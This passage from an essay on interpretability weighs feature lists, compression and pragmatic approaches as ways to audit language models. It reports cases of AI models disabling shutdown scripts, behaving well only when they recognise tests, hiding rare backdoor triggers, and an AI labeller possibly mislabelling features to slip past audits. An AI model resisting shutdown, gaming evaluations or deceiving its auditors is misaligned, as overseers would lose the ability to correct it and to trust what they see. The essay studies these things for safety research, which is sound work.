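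Google DeepMind has covered more models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, along with tools that span several layers. They offer these for studying complex, multi-step behaviours. Google DeepMind's web page *Gemma Scope* describes the result as splitting a model into millions of features, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also puts the number in the millions. Yet the team behind the release no longer prioritises basic research on SAEs, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

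A dictionary with millions of entries can still be far from complete. The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku includes error nodes to represent what its dictionary misses. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated in 2024 that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a single layer usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed that this seemed true, but warned that converting prediction error into computing power is difficult. Newer SAEs may do better. Bushnaq also argued, without relying on that conversion, that a dictionary could miss half of a model's features, or even 90% of them, and raise the prediction error by only a small fraction of a unit. A low error is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary is complete.

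Rare features are the hardest to rule out. Olah guessed that his own name might come up once in a hundred million tokens, or once in a billion. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, a feature that occurs once in a hundred million would be active about 100 times, while one that occurs once in a trillion would have about a 1% chance of being active. An SAE cannot learn a feature that was never active in its training data, and a hidden trigger for bad behaviour could easily be rare enough to be missing from that data.

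If neurons were the features, the list would be complete from the start, because a model has a known number of them. This is true at least for the layers that contain neurons; the attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, need separate treatment. The descriptions of the neurons might still be incomplete. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have a single function, or one that matters far more than the rest. They also found some neurons with several unrelated functions, and one neuron for Colorado that has a rare second use for tornadoes. Cammarata puts the share of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B that nobody yet understands at 2% to 4%. At that rate, the list for a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, would have 40,000 to 80,000 blank entries.

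The choice of model may have helped Tigges and colleagues. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few blocks of neurons and leaves the others idle. Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that such models would have less superposition, because they can have more neurons for the same amount of computation. In two other models of this type, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent cleanness came from how the router sorted the tokens. The same check has not yet been done on the Qwen model. Cammarata reports roughly similar results for mixture-of-experts models and ordinary ones, which suggests that the router doesn't fully explain the apparent cleanness.

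### Who would read the entries

Checking a list of millions of features would take more work than reading it. At a minute per feature, one person working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need 250 years to read descriptions of 30 million features. A team of 250 could do it in a year, which is not an absurd amount of work for a model that millions of people use. But a minute isn't long enough to find out whether a description is right. Olah and his colleagues wrote two papers on curve detectors alone, and tested their understanding by rebuilding the whole circuit from scratch.

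So researchers have turned to AI systems to write the descriptions. According to Cammarata, who started an early attempt at OpenAI in 2023, that project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on each neuron and describe it. Given the description, another model could tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, they undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The two projects used different models and tests, so the figures don't measure progress exactly, but AI labelling has plainly improved a lot.

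The descriptions aren't yet accurate enough to certify a list. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand and its description gives the wrong answer 5% of the time in either direction. An auditor using it to find those passages would get more than 50 false alarms for each passage correctly identified. The descriptions are also most precise for a neuron's strongest activations. Tigges and colleagues have good reason to concentrate on these, because silencing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert blocks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. But that is an average over ordinary text, so an auditor who wants to rule something out can't assume that the weak activations never matter.

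Many labels also describe the text that makes a neuron fire but leave out what the neuron then does. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of the fourth Gospel. Its automated description doesn't mention John. An auditor who searched the labels for what the model might say or do would miss this neuron, so a usable list needs to describe each feature's effects as well as what activates it.

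Another difficulty is that a description that fits a neuron's activations on existing text may not fit its response to something new. This matters because one of the original reasons for this research was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone had seen it, as testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Tigges and colleagues partly tested whether descriptions hold for new text by having a model write text from them. This text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions do capture something beyond the examples. But text written to match a description won't reveal a second use that the description leaves out.

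Olah would prefer people to do the analysis if at all possible, partly as a matter of taste. He compares automated interpretability with the four colour theorem, whose computer proof people can't follow. His more serious reason is that an AI used to audit other AIs might not be trustworthy. Workarounds may exist, but Olah expects many of them to make interpretability fail in the same circumstances as other safety methods. For example, if developers already rely on AI systems to watch a model's behaviour and use similar systems to label its features, a shared blind spot could make both checks fail.

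Testing whether a description predicts a neuron's behaviour helps because it doesn't require trusting whoever wrote the description. But the judge is usually another model, and a dishonest labeller would only need to mislabel a few entries. If 10 of 30 million labels were deliberately misleading, a person who checked 10,000 at random would have about a 0.3% chance of finding even one. Olah suggests a compromise in which AI speeds up the work and people verify the important parts. That would be a safeguard if people could identify those parts without relying on the labels.

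### Reading a model to learn about the world

Gaps in the list would matter much less for microscope AI, another of Olah's proposals. In Hubinger's account, developers would train a model to predict data and then study its internals to see what it had learned about the world. People would use those findings to make decisions, and the model itself would take no action. Olah's example is Google Translate, where a microscope would give users access to what the system learned about language rather than just its translations.

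Microscope AI needs parts that researchers can interpret correctly, because a researcher who misreads a feature may come away with a false belief about language, chemistry or whatever the data describe. It doesn't need all the parts. If a researcher finds an unknown regularity in grammar by studying one circuit, linguists can check it against real sentences, and it holds even if the other circuits remain unread. A missing feature means a missed discovery, whereas in enumerative safety it could be the dangerous feature, and the auditor would have vouched for the model anyway. Microscope AI gets its safety mainly from keeping the model from acting, so it doesn't depend on a proof that the model contains nothing dangerous.

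Olah agreed that agents, AI systems that act for themselves, would probably outcompete microscopes, and he placed most of his hopes in other uses of interpretability. He also expected a limit to what people could read. He hypothesized that a network's concepts become clearer as it improves, up to about human level, then stay crisp but become alien. Hubinger suspects that readers with AI help could keep up for longer. But the microscope would then have the same problem as the labels, because people would be learning about the world from an AI's description of another AI.

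## Views that reject both standards

Supporters of the two standards disagree about the form a complete account of a model should take, but both groups assume that such an account is worth having. Some critics think a complete account that people can use is impossible. Others think it is too early to worry about completeness, or that safety work doesn't need it.

### A terabyte of weights and a paragraph of text

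*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that researchers want a description of a huge model that is detailed but also short enough for a person to work with, ideally within short-term memory. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. It seems unlikely that anyone could compress a model's behaviour that far. If someone did, this would suggest that the model could have been much smaller and more efficient in the first place.

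The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes the more general worry that as systems become more complex, faithful explanations of them also grow, until the explanations are useless to people.

This argument is convincing against a paragraph-length account, but the compression standard allows much longer ones. An account a thousand times shorter than a terabyte would still be a gigabyte of text, or about 1,700 novels. One person could read it in five or six years of full-time work, and it would easily meet the global compression standard. AI Frontiers also accepts that researchers can compress models "significantly" by identifying their core features. Hinton's remark has a similar limit, because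 a short rule can exist without anyone having thought of it, as the network that learned modular addition shows.

This argument applies even less to a list of parts, because people read a list one entry at a time, so the limits of short-term memory apply to each entry and not to the whole list. Olah's car detector, which looks for windows above wheels, is easy to understand even if no simple rule defines a car.

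The claim that a short explanation would make the large model unnecessary holds only for a complete account that takes little compute to run, such as the short program that replaces the table of a million sums. An explanation that leaves part of the model unexplained can't replace it, and even a complete, short description may take a lot of compute to run. Suppose a network learns the board game Go only by playing against itself. If the hardware always gives the same results, the training program and its random seed determine every weight, so together they are an exact description of the network and probably a very short one. But nobody could use that description to play Go without repeating the whole training run, and it doesn't explain how the network chooses a move.

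The essay's point about edge cases is more serious. Much of a model's complexity handles situations where no simple rule gives the right answer. According to AI Frontiers, compression loses these cases, which are often where the risks arise.

Compression can preserve exceptions. In the altered table of sums, the rule plus a list of exceptions reproduces every entry and is still far shorter than the table.

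However, suppose that half of the million entries were arbitrary. Marking which ones would take a million bits, and stating their values would take 5.5 million. The complete account would be about 40% shorter than the table and would meet the compression standard, yet nobody would claim to understand the table. If a language model is mostly special cases, researchers could compress it and gain very little understanding. The essay does not estimate what share of a model consists of such cases, and the strength of the argument depends on that share.

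The essay's history of failed methods is more of a problem for the list of parts. In 2021, researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in BERT, an early language model, and found a compelling pattern that vanished when they used a different data set. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. An auditor who had listed either finding would have had a readable entry that was wrong or incomplete. The neuron descriptions of 2026 are better tested, but the second uses of the "John" and Colorado neurons show that they can still be incomplete.

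An essay in AI Frontiers concludes that researchers should start from high-level properties, as meteorologists study the weather without tracing every molecule. It favours representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses those patterns, for example to make a model more honest. The essay notes that models often keep the same overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, and infers that individual components matter less than their organisation. But the behaviour could also persist because several layers do similar work, in which case a description of each layer would still be informative.

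A bigger difficulty with this conclusion is that a high-level description usually leaves out more edge cases than a detailed one. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because their effects average out, but the effect of a hidden trigger in a model does not. If the danger lies in the exceptions, the essay's argument counts against its own recommendation at least as much as against a long list. The essay's answer is that developers can set safety objectives, then directly assess and engineer a model's representations to meet them. That may well make bad behaviour rarer, but developers can only assess the model on the inputs they choose, so this can't establish by itself that bad behaviour is absent.

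### The engine before the car

Bushnaq thinks arguments about completeness and description length are "premature and beside the point". Bushnaq does not understand how OpenAI's 2023 language model GPT-4 can talk at all, much as a 17th-century scholar wouldn't understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. A blueprint of every plate and cable would be little help to the scholar, who first needs to know how a combustion engine works. For a language model, the equivalent would be a sketch of code that could talk and that Bushnaq could write by hand, without training a model.

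Bushnaq guesses that database entries and memorised word sequences take up much of GPT-4's weights. They could also make up most of a complete list of features. Researchers need a way to extract them and should look at a few to see the general pattern, but after that most of them won't matter for the basic question. Bushnaq's larger aim is a science of how minds work. For example, nobody knows how to express the concept of a strawberry mathematically, yet GPT-4 can answer questions about strawberries. Understanding how it does so might make such concepts less mysterious, and Bushnaq thinks much of the research needed to align a superintelligence can't properly start without this kind of knowledge.

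Bushnaq's view is close to the compression view, although Bushnaq dismisses the debate about length. The principle of the combustion engine is a compressed description of what millions of different cars have in common. Bushnaq also co-wrote the papers on parameter decomposition, which use description length to choose between explanations. The disagreement is over whether researchers should now try to account for everything in one particular model.

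One commenter on Bushnaq's post replied that the short principle may not exist, and that language models may have no "key internal gears" for a sketch to capture. They guessed that something close to what Bushnaq wants does exist but would be disappointing, and that there might also be an extremely complex account that would enlighten anyone who understood all of it. Another commenter suspected that every transformer is a vast pile of heuristics, except where its task has a simple algorithm, as modular arithmetic does.

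The commenters discussed a good test case, the TinyStories models, small networks that write children's stories. One of them has a single layer and 21 million parameters. Its sentences are mostly grammatical, but its stories soon stop making sense. A two-layer model's stories are much more coherent. One commenter described the single-layer model as basically statistics about sequences of two or three words, with some slightly more complicated variants. If so, its principle is simple but may not reveal much about GPT-4. Another expected that translating a model of this size into readable code would produce tens to hundreds of megabytes. At two bytes per parameter, the single-layer model takes up 42 megabytes, so the code might be no shorter than the weights and would then fail the compression standard. The commenter still thought that reading even a sample of the code would be fascinating.

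Another reply was that researchers who work upwards from the parts may need accurate accounts of arbitrary parts to answer even a basic question, such as how GPT-4 talks. The scholar could find the Corolla's engine by removing things until the car no longer moved, but this may not work for a language model. Another comment in the thread suggests that someone could destroy 95% of GPT-4's circuits without changing its predictions much, because the remaining 5% might be enough for the most common cases. If so, researchers can't easily tell which circuits correspond to the engine before they understand them. The person who made the first reply agreed, however, that it seems good to work on basic questions from the top down.

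Jason Gross objected to the blueprint comparison on different grounds. He argued that the thing to compress is the record of a model's computation on all its training data, not the list of its weights.

Bushnaq's argument works best as advice about what to study first. Someone who understands combustion still can't tell whether a particular Corolla has a cut brake line. In the same way, a general theory of how language models talk might not reveal whether one of them has memorised a trigger for bad behaviour, since the trigger could be an entry in the database that Bushnaq wants to set aside. In the debate *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie summarised Bushnaq as hoping for mathematical guarantees that a model will behave correctly at scale. Bushnaq accepted this only as roughly the right direction. Any such guarantee would have to cover the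 memorised entries too, so completeness would matter again to anyone vouching for a specific model.

### Judging interpretability by its uses

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. The team concedes that this is giving up "in a strictly technical sense". It thinks that nearly complete reverse-engineering isn't necessary for making advanced AI safe, and that most additional researchers would achieve more by working on specific safety problems.

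The Google DeepMind team gives several reasons why a full account seems far off. SAEs leave an error that shows no sign of going away, and larger dictionaries keep revealing concepts that smaller ones missed. When researchers switch off one component, others may compensate, which makes the experiment hard to interpret. Models now also reason at length and use external tools, so explaining how they produce a single token covers less of what they do. The team doesn't claim that full understanding is impossible, and wants work on it to continue as one bet among several.

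Under the pragmatic approach, researchers choose a goal that would help with safety, such as preventing models from behaving differently when they are being tested. They then pick a "proxy task", something they can measure on today's models that should track progress towards the goal. They try simple methods first and develop complicated ones only if those fail. Researchers can still explore out of curiosity, but the team suggests that after about two weeks they look for a task to test their findings on.

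The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and improved how accurately they reconstructed activations, but it couldn't say what a given level of error meant or how low the error had to be. It now thinks that even ambitious reverse-engineering should be judged by its results on tasks, rather than by compression or local comprehensibility. By that standard, neither a short explanation nor a long list of readable features is much of a success unless it helps someone do something.

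In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda credits a few case studies with shaping the approach. The written announcement describes one of them, from Anthropic, in detail. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Researchers used just one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

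The researchers understood the model only very incompletely, yet they exposed a problem that the ordinary tests had missed. Even this presence claim needs some care, because the direction they subtracted might have carried something related to misalignment, and subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour directly. Google DeepMind raises this possibility but doubts that it explains the result. If the rate had stayed at 0%, the researchers would have learned much less, since the model might still have recognised the tests in some other way.

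Another case needed no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Nanda's team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the prompt made clear that shutting down took priority, the model always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models, which OpenAI built for programming, occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

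### The part that nobody has explained

Nanda's team believes networks have some legible structure, which explains the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy heuristics that also affect performance. It thinks interpretability has mostly succeeded with the legible structure, and it is willing to use strategies that "ignore/bound" the rest. If researchers can establish a limit on the harm the heuristics could cause, they may not need to understand them. But ignoring the heuristics would mean ignoring the edge cases where, according to AI Frontiers, the danger is likely to be.

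Nanda and three other people had discussed a version of this problem in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023). One participant estimated that if an explanation of GPT-4 recovered less than about 98% of its performance, measured from a baseline of simple word statistics, the resulting model would be only as good as GPT-3.5, its weaker predecessor. An explanation that recovered 90% might therefore cover only abilities that safer models already had. In GPT-2 Small, researchers had explained 77% of the effect of one well-studied component, or 30% to 40% with a more specific explanation. The discussion suggested a threshold of about 99% for large models.

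The best answer in that discussion was that most of the safety-relevant difference between the two models might come from a few crucial places where GPT-4 succeeds and GPT-3.5 fails, rather than from GPT-4 being slightly better everywhere. Researchers could study those places directly. This is a good reason to think partial understanding can be useful when a worrying behaviour has already appeared, but it helps less when nobody knows where to look. The participant who gave this answer was fairly pessimistic about enumerative safety, and expected that a list of features would need to be about 99.9% complete before anyone could rule out a deceptive one.

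### Criticisms of the pragmatic approach

*Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly endorses the change of direction but warns about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it. As researchers improve their results on a proxy task, those results may become a worse guide to progress on the safety goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only thoughts like "I should lie now", which could get an excellent score and still miss strategic deception. The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without serving the goal.

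A proxy task can also become less useful as models change. Researchers can sometimes extract a secret by making a model begin its answer with words like "My secret plan is". One commenter on the announcement argued that this works partly because current models don't expect it, and suggested training a model to expect the trick and then testing it again. Someone replied that they preferred to study real models wherever these offer a good proxy, because this is more realistic. Both positions seem reasonable, but success on current models is weaker evidence about a model that knows how researchers are studying it.

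Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that the approach combines two goals that don't belong together. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, but on a proxy task, researchers who do this work compete with simpler methods that avoid it. Research will then survive if it improves the score, even if it teaches nobody anything about the model. Yogesh's example is a method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers warn that the describing model could infer things that the activations don't contain. It might then describe a model as thinking about being tested when it wasn't, and the description would be a poor guide to the model's reasoning and safety.

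Some proxy tasks avoid this problem because they test understanding. In one experiment that Google DeepMind cites, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to find it. To succeed, they had to learn something true about the model. The score could still mislead, because the investigators had access to data that included suspicious training documents, and some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

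Other critics worry that work on proxy tasks would never lead to some discoveries. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares interpretability to glassmaking in Murano, near Venice, where artisans around 1600 made spectacles that let people keep reading and working. Galileo used Murano glass to build a better telescope, whose military value impressed the Venetian senators, and then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use. A reader objected that Galileo's curiosity wasn't idle, because he hoped to learn about the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and added this context to the essay. This narrows the disagreement, since Nanda's team also wants some researchers to follow their curiosity. The team thinks too many already do, because they enjoy it.

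The Claude Sonnet 4.5 result is fairly good evidence for Bau's view. According to Google DeepMind, that work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. Jack Lindsey, whose team did the work, finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful during the research. Nanda's team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so it is more likely than most to find something important by chance.

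Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the original ambition more directly. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) compares full understanding to using a debugger, which lets programmers inspect a program as it runs. Without one, they have to print a few values at a time and guess what is happening. Gao also argues that understanding why a safety method works should make it easier to predict when it will fail on future models.

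Gao points to real progress since 2022, when researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But these circuits come from models they trained from scratch to have few connections, where randomly chosen neurons are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits. Gao also admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest available tests of understanding. Gao takes this to mean there is plenty of room for measurable progress, but it also supports Nanda's view that full understanding is far away.

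A commenter on Gao's post argued that full human understanding is unattainable because AI systems absorb much of the world's detail, which is more than any person can hold. In the commenter's view, looking up the relevant details for each question wouldn't be enough, because a person who wanted to be certain of the answer would also have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes it wrong. The commenter had once hoped for convincing arguments that fall short of proof, but now thinks that effects such as components compensating for one another make this hard in practice. The Alignment Research Center is trying to develop such arguments in a form that algorithms can use.

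If the commenter is right, neither a compact account nor a list of features will let a person rule out a behaviour with certainty. The pragmatic approach cannot rule out hidden structure either. In the discussion of the announcement, one defender of the approach wrote that this kind of work could prevent a catastrophe, "though not necessarily in a way where we can know" beforehand that the problem has been solved. That may be reason enough to do the work, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know beforehand whether the problem has been solved.

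## Which length should be counted

The largest model that the Gemma Scope 2 tools cover has 27 billion parameters, but according to Google DeepMind (2025), the tools have more than a trillion. Some of that is probably duplication, since developers often release several dictionaries for the same layer. Even so, the tools are not a shorter version of the models. Sharkey and others still defend sparse dictionaries as a form of compression because they don't think the dictionaries should be compared with the weights.

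People have measured explanations against four different things:

- the network's weights
- the record of its runs on a whole data set, which lists what happens inside the network at every token
- a literal description of what happens on one input
- the shortest program that behaves the same way as the network

### One dictionary, four comparisons

Gemma 2 9B is a Google model with about 9 billion weights and 42 layers, each with 3,584 dimensions. *HalluSAE* (2026), which uses SAEs to detect when the model makes things up, has 131,072 features per layer, with about 31 active at a time. Suppose every weight, activation and feature strength takes four bytes. The reader receives the decoder once, then a list of the active features for each token, as in the bit count by Ayonrinde and colleagues.

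The decoder has 131,072 × 3,584 numbers per layer, or about 470 million. Over 42 layers that comes to 79 gigabytes, while the model's weights take up 36, so the dictionary fails as a compressed description of the weights.

The raw activations for one token in one layer take 3,584 × 32 = 114,688 bits. Naming an active feature takes 17 bits and stating its strength takes 32, so describing the activations with 31 active features takes 31 × (17 + 32) = 1,519 bits, about 75 times fewer.

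For the record of the runs, a realistic data set is the 8 billion tokens on which Google DeepMind trained Gemma 2 dictionaries of this size. The lengths are then:

| What the reader receives | Gigabytes |
|---|---|
| The weights | 36 |
| The dictionary | 79 |
| The raw record of activations in all 42 layers | 4,800,000 |
| The same record written in features, plus the dictionary | 64,000 |
| The weights plus the text | 68 |

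The dictionary is more than twice as long as the weights, but it makes the record of activations about 75 times shorter. The space saved exceeds the length of the dictionary after about 133,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. That token count is close to the number of features because each entry in the decoder takes as much space as the raw activations for one token.

The saving depends on accepting some error. Google DeepMind suspects that even small errors at this point in the network can significantly affect the model's predictions. An exact record would also have to include the errors, which at full precision would take up nearly as much space as the original activations.

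The last row of the table is a bigger problem for the dictionary. Anyone who has the weights and the text can run the model and regenerate the whole record exactly from 68 gigabytes, while the features take more than 900 times as many bits. The shortest program that regenerates the record can't be much longer than 68 gigabytes and may be far shorter, so the dictionary is much longer than the shortest description.

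The features have an advantage only if we also count the reader's computation. Running the model takes roughly 9 billion multiplications per token, while rebuilding the activations from the listed features takes about 4.7 million, some 1,900 times fewer. Google DeepMind faced this choice between storage and computation, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations (over 20 million gigabytes) after calculating that keeping them for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as generating them once more.

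### Sharkey and Jenner on what SAEs shorten

Sharkey, who co-founded Apollo Research and now works at Goodfire, argued for counting the length of the record in a discussion of Sparsify, his 2024 research agenda. In the agenda, he called for short, accurate descriptions of networks. He favoured SAEs partly because their sparsity penalty leaves few features active on any one data point, which he took to mean a shorter description.

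Erik Jenner, another AI safety researcher, doubted that SAEs shorten anything in a meaningful sense. Their features are sparser, but there are more of them and the prediction error is higher. Jenner thought it would be hard to find a description much shorter than the network's parameters. The shortest program with the same performance would probably be far shorter than the network, but it would look nothing like a network, and he saw no reason why SAEs should bring researchers closer to it. He also thought the length of the description of a single input was a poor measure, because with enough features only one would need to be active at a time, and such a description would not be useful.

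Sharkey replied that researchers should describe the network together with its data, rather than the network alone. If a network computes in superposition, the computation it performs depends on which features are active, so researchers can't understand it without the data. The network and its data are together much larger than the network, so a description can be longer than the network and still compress the two together.

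This also gave Sharkey a reason to reject a dictionary with one entry per data point, because its length grows in proportion to the data. A better description would treat a new text as a new combination of circuits that researchers had already described.

Another commenter objected that the combined object is larger only by a constant factor, because developers often train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Sharkey answered that its size grows with the network's size multiplied by the data set's size, since every piece of data interacts with the weights. The commenter seems to have meant the weights and text stored side by side, which take 68 gigabytes in the Gemma example, while Sharkey seems to have meant the record of the weights acting on the text, which takes millions of gigabytes.

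Jenner also objected that if a large rise in prediction error is acceptable, training a smaller model could also shorten the description. Sharkey said that a smaller network with the same performance would presumably do more of its computation in superposition, and that the description of the network and data would hardly change.

But Jenner was talking about a smaller model that performs worse. Bushnaq estimated in 2024 that inserting an SAE into one layer could reduce performance as much as training with only a tenth of the computing power. If developers cut the model and its training data in equal proportion, that much computing power would be enough to train a model with about a third of the original's parameters, and its record would be shorter too.

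A better answer to Jenner is that the smaller model isn't a description of the original. It may reach similar predictions by different means, and then knowing it would save few bits in recording the original's activations. Counting length against a record of activations only makes sense if they come from the model researchers want to explain.

Jenner then asked for a definition of description length on which SAEs do especially well, and tried three:

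- One could allow any program that approximately prints the network and its data. Very short programs would probably beat SAEs easily.
- One could allow only fixed arrangements of linear maps and count their parameters. SAEs have more of these, and it is unclear in what sense they would explain the data.
- One could count the connections in a circuit of arithmetic operations that approximates the network on the data. SAEs might gain here if features connect sparsely, but Jenner wasn't sure that they would beat even the original network, let alone one with its unimportant weights removed.

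Jenner summarized Sharkey's view, and Sharkey accepted the summary. An SAE describes only the network, and that description is longer than a plain one in terms of neurons. To describe the network together with its data, one lists which parts are active on each sample and then compresses the list. Jenner replied that this account depended mostly on the words "parts", "active" and "compress", and doubted that anyone had even a good intuitive understanding of them. Sharkey wanted a more formal version but didn't feel well placed to supply one.

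The Gemma figures support Jenner's point about "compress". More than 99% of the 64,000 gigabytes is the list of active features, which grows with every token, as Sharkey's rejected dictionary does, but about 75 times more slowly. Doing better would require finding regularities across texts, and neither a sparse dictionary nor the later bit count for SAEs involves looking for them.

The representation cost that Gauderis and colleagues define partly addresses how to divide a network into parts. Finer parts are individually simpler, but there are more of them to state and connect. The cost accounts for this tradeoff, so it can be used to compare two ways of dividing the same network. It doesn't determine which kinds of part to consider in the first place.

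### Counting the work

During the exchange, someone suggested defining an explanation as a formal proof about the network's behaviour. Jason Gross, a researcher in interpretability and software verification, has developed this idea. For Gross, as in the reply to Bushnaq's blueprint comparison, an explanation should be shorter than the program trace of running the network on every data point in its training text. The trace is a fuller version of the record, with every arithmetic operation written out.

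In the podcast interview *40* (Filan, 2025), Daniel Filan objected to Gross that replacing the network with something simpler seems to compress the model rather than the trace. Gross answered with the example of making a network's hidden layer much wider and training it to be sparse. This "is a decompression of the network", since it adds parameters, but each data point then needs much less work, so the trace can get shorter.

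For this to hold, the length of a proof has to reflect the work of checking it. Otherwise a proof could consist of the weights, the text and an instruction to run the model, which is the 68-gigabyte trick again. In Filan's interview, Gross suggests either writing the proof in a system where every step must appear or measuring how long the proof takes to check. The effort of finding the proof doesn't count, so the Gemma example leaves out the computation used to train the dictionary and to run the model to see which features are active.

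A program can be much shorter than the explanation of its output. A hash function, for example, scrambles its input into a short string that looks random. A few lines of code can compute the hash of the first 2,000 prime numbers, but explaining why the hash has that value may require following the whole computation.

Adding every pair of even numbers below 1,000 takes 250,000 steps, while a proof that all the sums are even takes a few lines. So an explanation in Gross's sense can also be far shorter than the trace, but only if the computation has regularities that the proof can use. The experiments that tested this used very small networks.

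A large dictionary doesn't automatically give a short proof, even by Gross's measure. In the approach Gross described to Filan, a proof treats features separately, so it also has to bound how much they interfere with one another. Checking them in pairs takes about as much computation as running the network n² times, where n is the number of features.

For 131,072 features, the pairwise check would take about 17 billion runs, twice the number of tokens in the example (8 billion). Running the model on the whole data set would take less computation. The pairwise check takes less only on larger data sets, such as a typical training text with trillions of tokens. With the 30 million features in the dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the check would take about 900 trillion runs. A dictionary can therefore be too large to compress the trace, even when few of its features are active at a time.

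Gross proposes this as a sensible default, not a complete check. Some features may interact in threes or fours, and the proof has to be longer to cover them. Where features hardly interact, there might be a shorter argument than checking every pair.

The choice of data matters as much as the choice of unit. One commenter on Sparsify argued that researchers need only understand the network's behaviour on its training data to understand everything that training taught it, and Sharkey roughly agreed. That seems plausible for studying what the network has learned, but a proof that covers only the training text doesn't establish what the model does on new text. Gauderis and colleagues similarly distinguish between testing an explanation on naturally occurring data, which shows whether it matches what people observe, and testing it under interventions, which shows whether it has the causes right.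 An auditor would want the record to include the interventions and inputs on which the model could fail, and each one adds to the brute-force length.

### Explanations that must work without the model

One commenter on Sparsify saw good reasons to expect a full explanation of a network to be about as long as the network. A manual for a ten-terabyte model would then be as long as ten million copies of *Moby-Dick*. Using concepts that people already have might reduce that to 100,000 copies. These are guesses, but several results now set a lower limit on the length of some explanations. All of them use the shortest program as the baseline.

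The simplest argument is in *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025). An explanation that gives the same output as the model on every input is a program for the model's behaviour, so it can't be shorter than the shortest such program. Any shorter explanation must be wrong on some input. The paper extends this to average error on data that leave some inputs out, but that step seems mistaken. If the data omitted the 1,000 altered entries in the table of sums, the plain rule for addition would be much shorter than a full account of the table and would never be wrong on the data.

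*Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*, a 2026 paper, applies similar reasoning to explanations that have to stand alone. Such an explanation must take inputs, produce outputs and be open to checking by someone who doesn't have the model. A rule or a list of features isn't enough for this. The explanation is a whole package, which includes:

- the rule itself
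- adapters that put inputs into the form the rule needs, and decoders or adapters that turn its results back into outputs
- a selector that says in which region the rule applies
- corrections for whatever the rule gets wrong
- a certificate that lets someone check the package

The paper defines the behaviour as a finite set of inputs with their outputs. Anyone with an exact package can reproduce these by a fixed routine. The routine adapts the input, selects the rule for that region, applies it, makes any correction and decodes the result. Together, the package and the routine are a program that simulates the model on those inputs. The routine adds only a constant number of bits, c, so

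length of package ≥ length of shortest program with the same behaviour − c

The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, and the more useful part of the paper is its list of what to count in an explanation's length. Researchers often report the length of a neat rule and leave out what is needed to apply it. In experiments on a variety of models, explanations were much longer when the missing parts were included. The paper recommends that researchers report everything on the list.

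For a sparse dictionary, the total length would include the encoder or the list of active features, the corrections for reconstruction error, and whatever turns the features into outputs. No exact description built from a dictionary could be much shorter than the shortest program that reproduces the network, however readable its entries. It could still be shorter than the weights, since a network may contain a lot of redundancy. We can't calculate how much shorter from this bound, because no general method can find the shortest program.

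An explanation that covers only part of the behaviour can be shorter, but only if that part is easy to specify. In the altered table of sums, an explanation limited to the entries that follow the rule for addition must identify the 1,000 that don't, which takes about 11,400 bits if they lie at random. If they were instead the 1,000 sums that begin with 417, a few words would identify them, even though the rule would cover the same share of the table.

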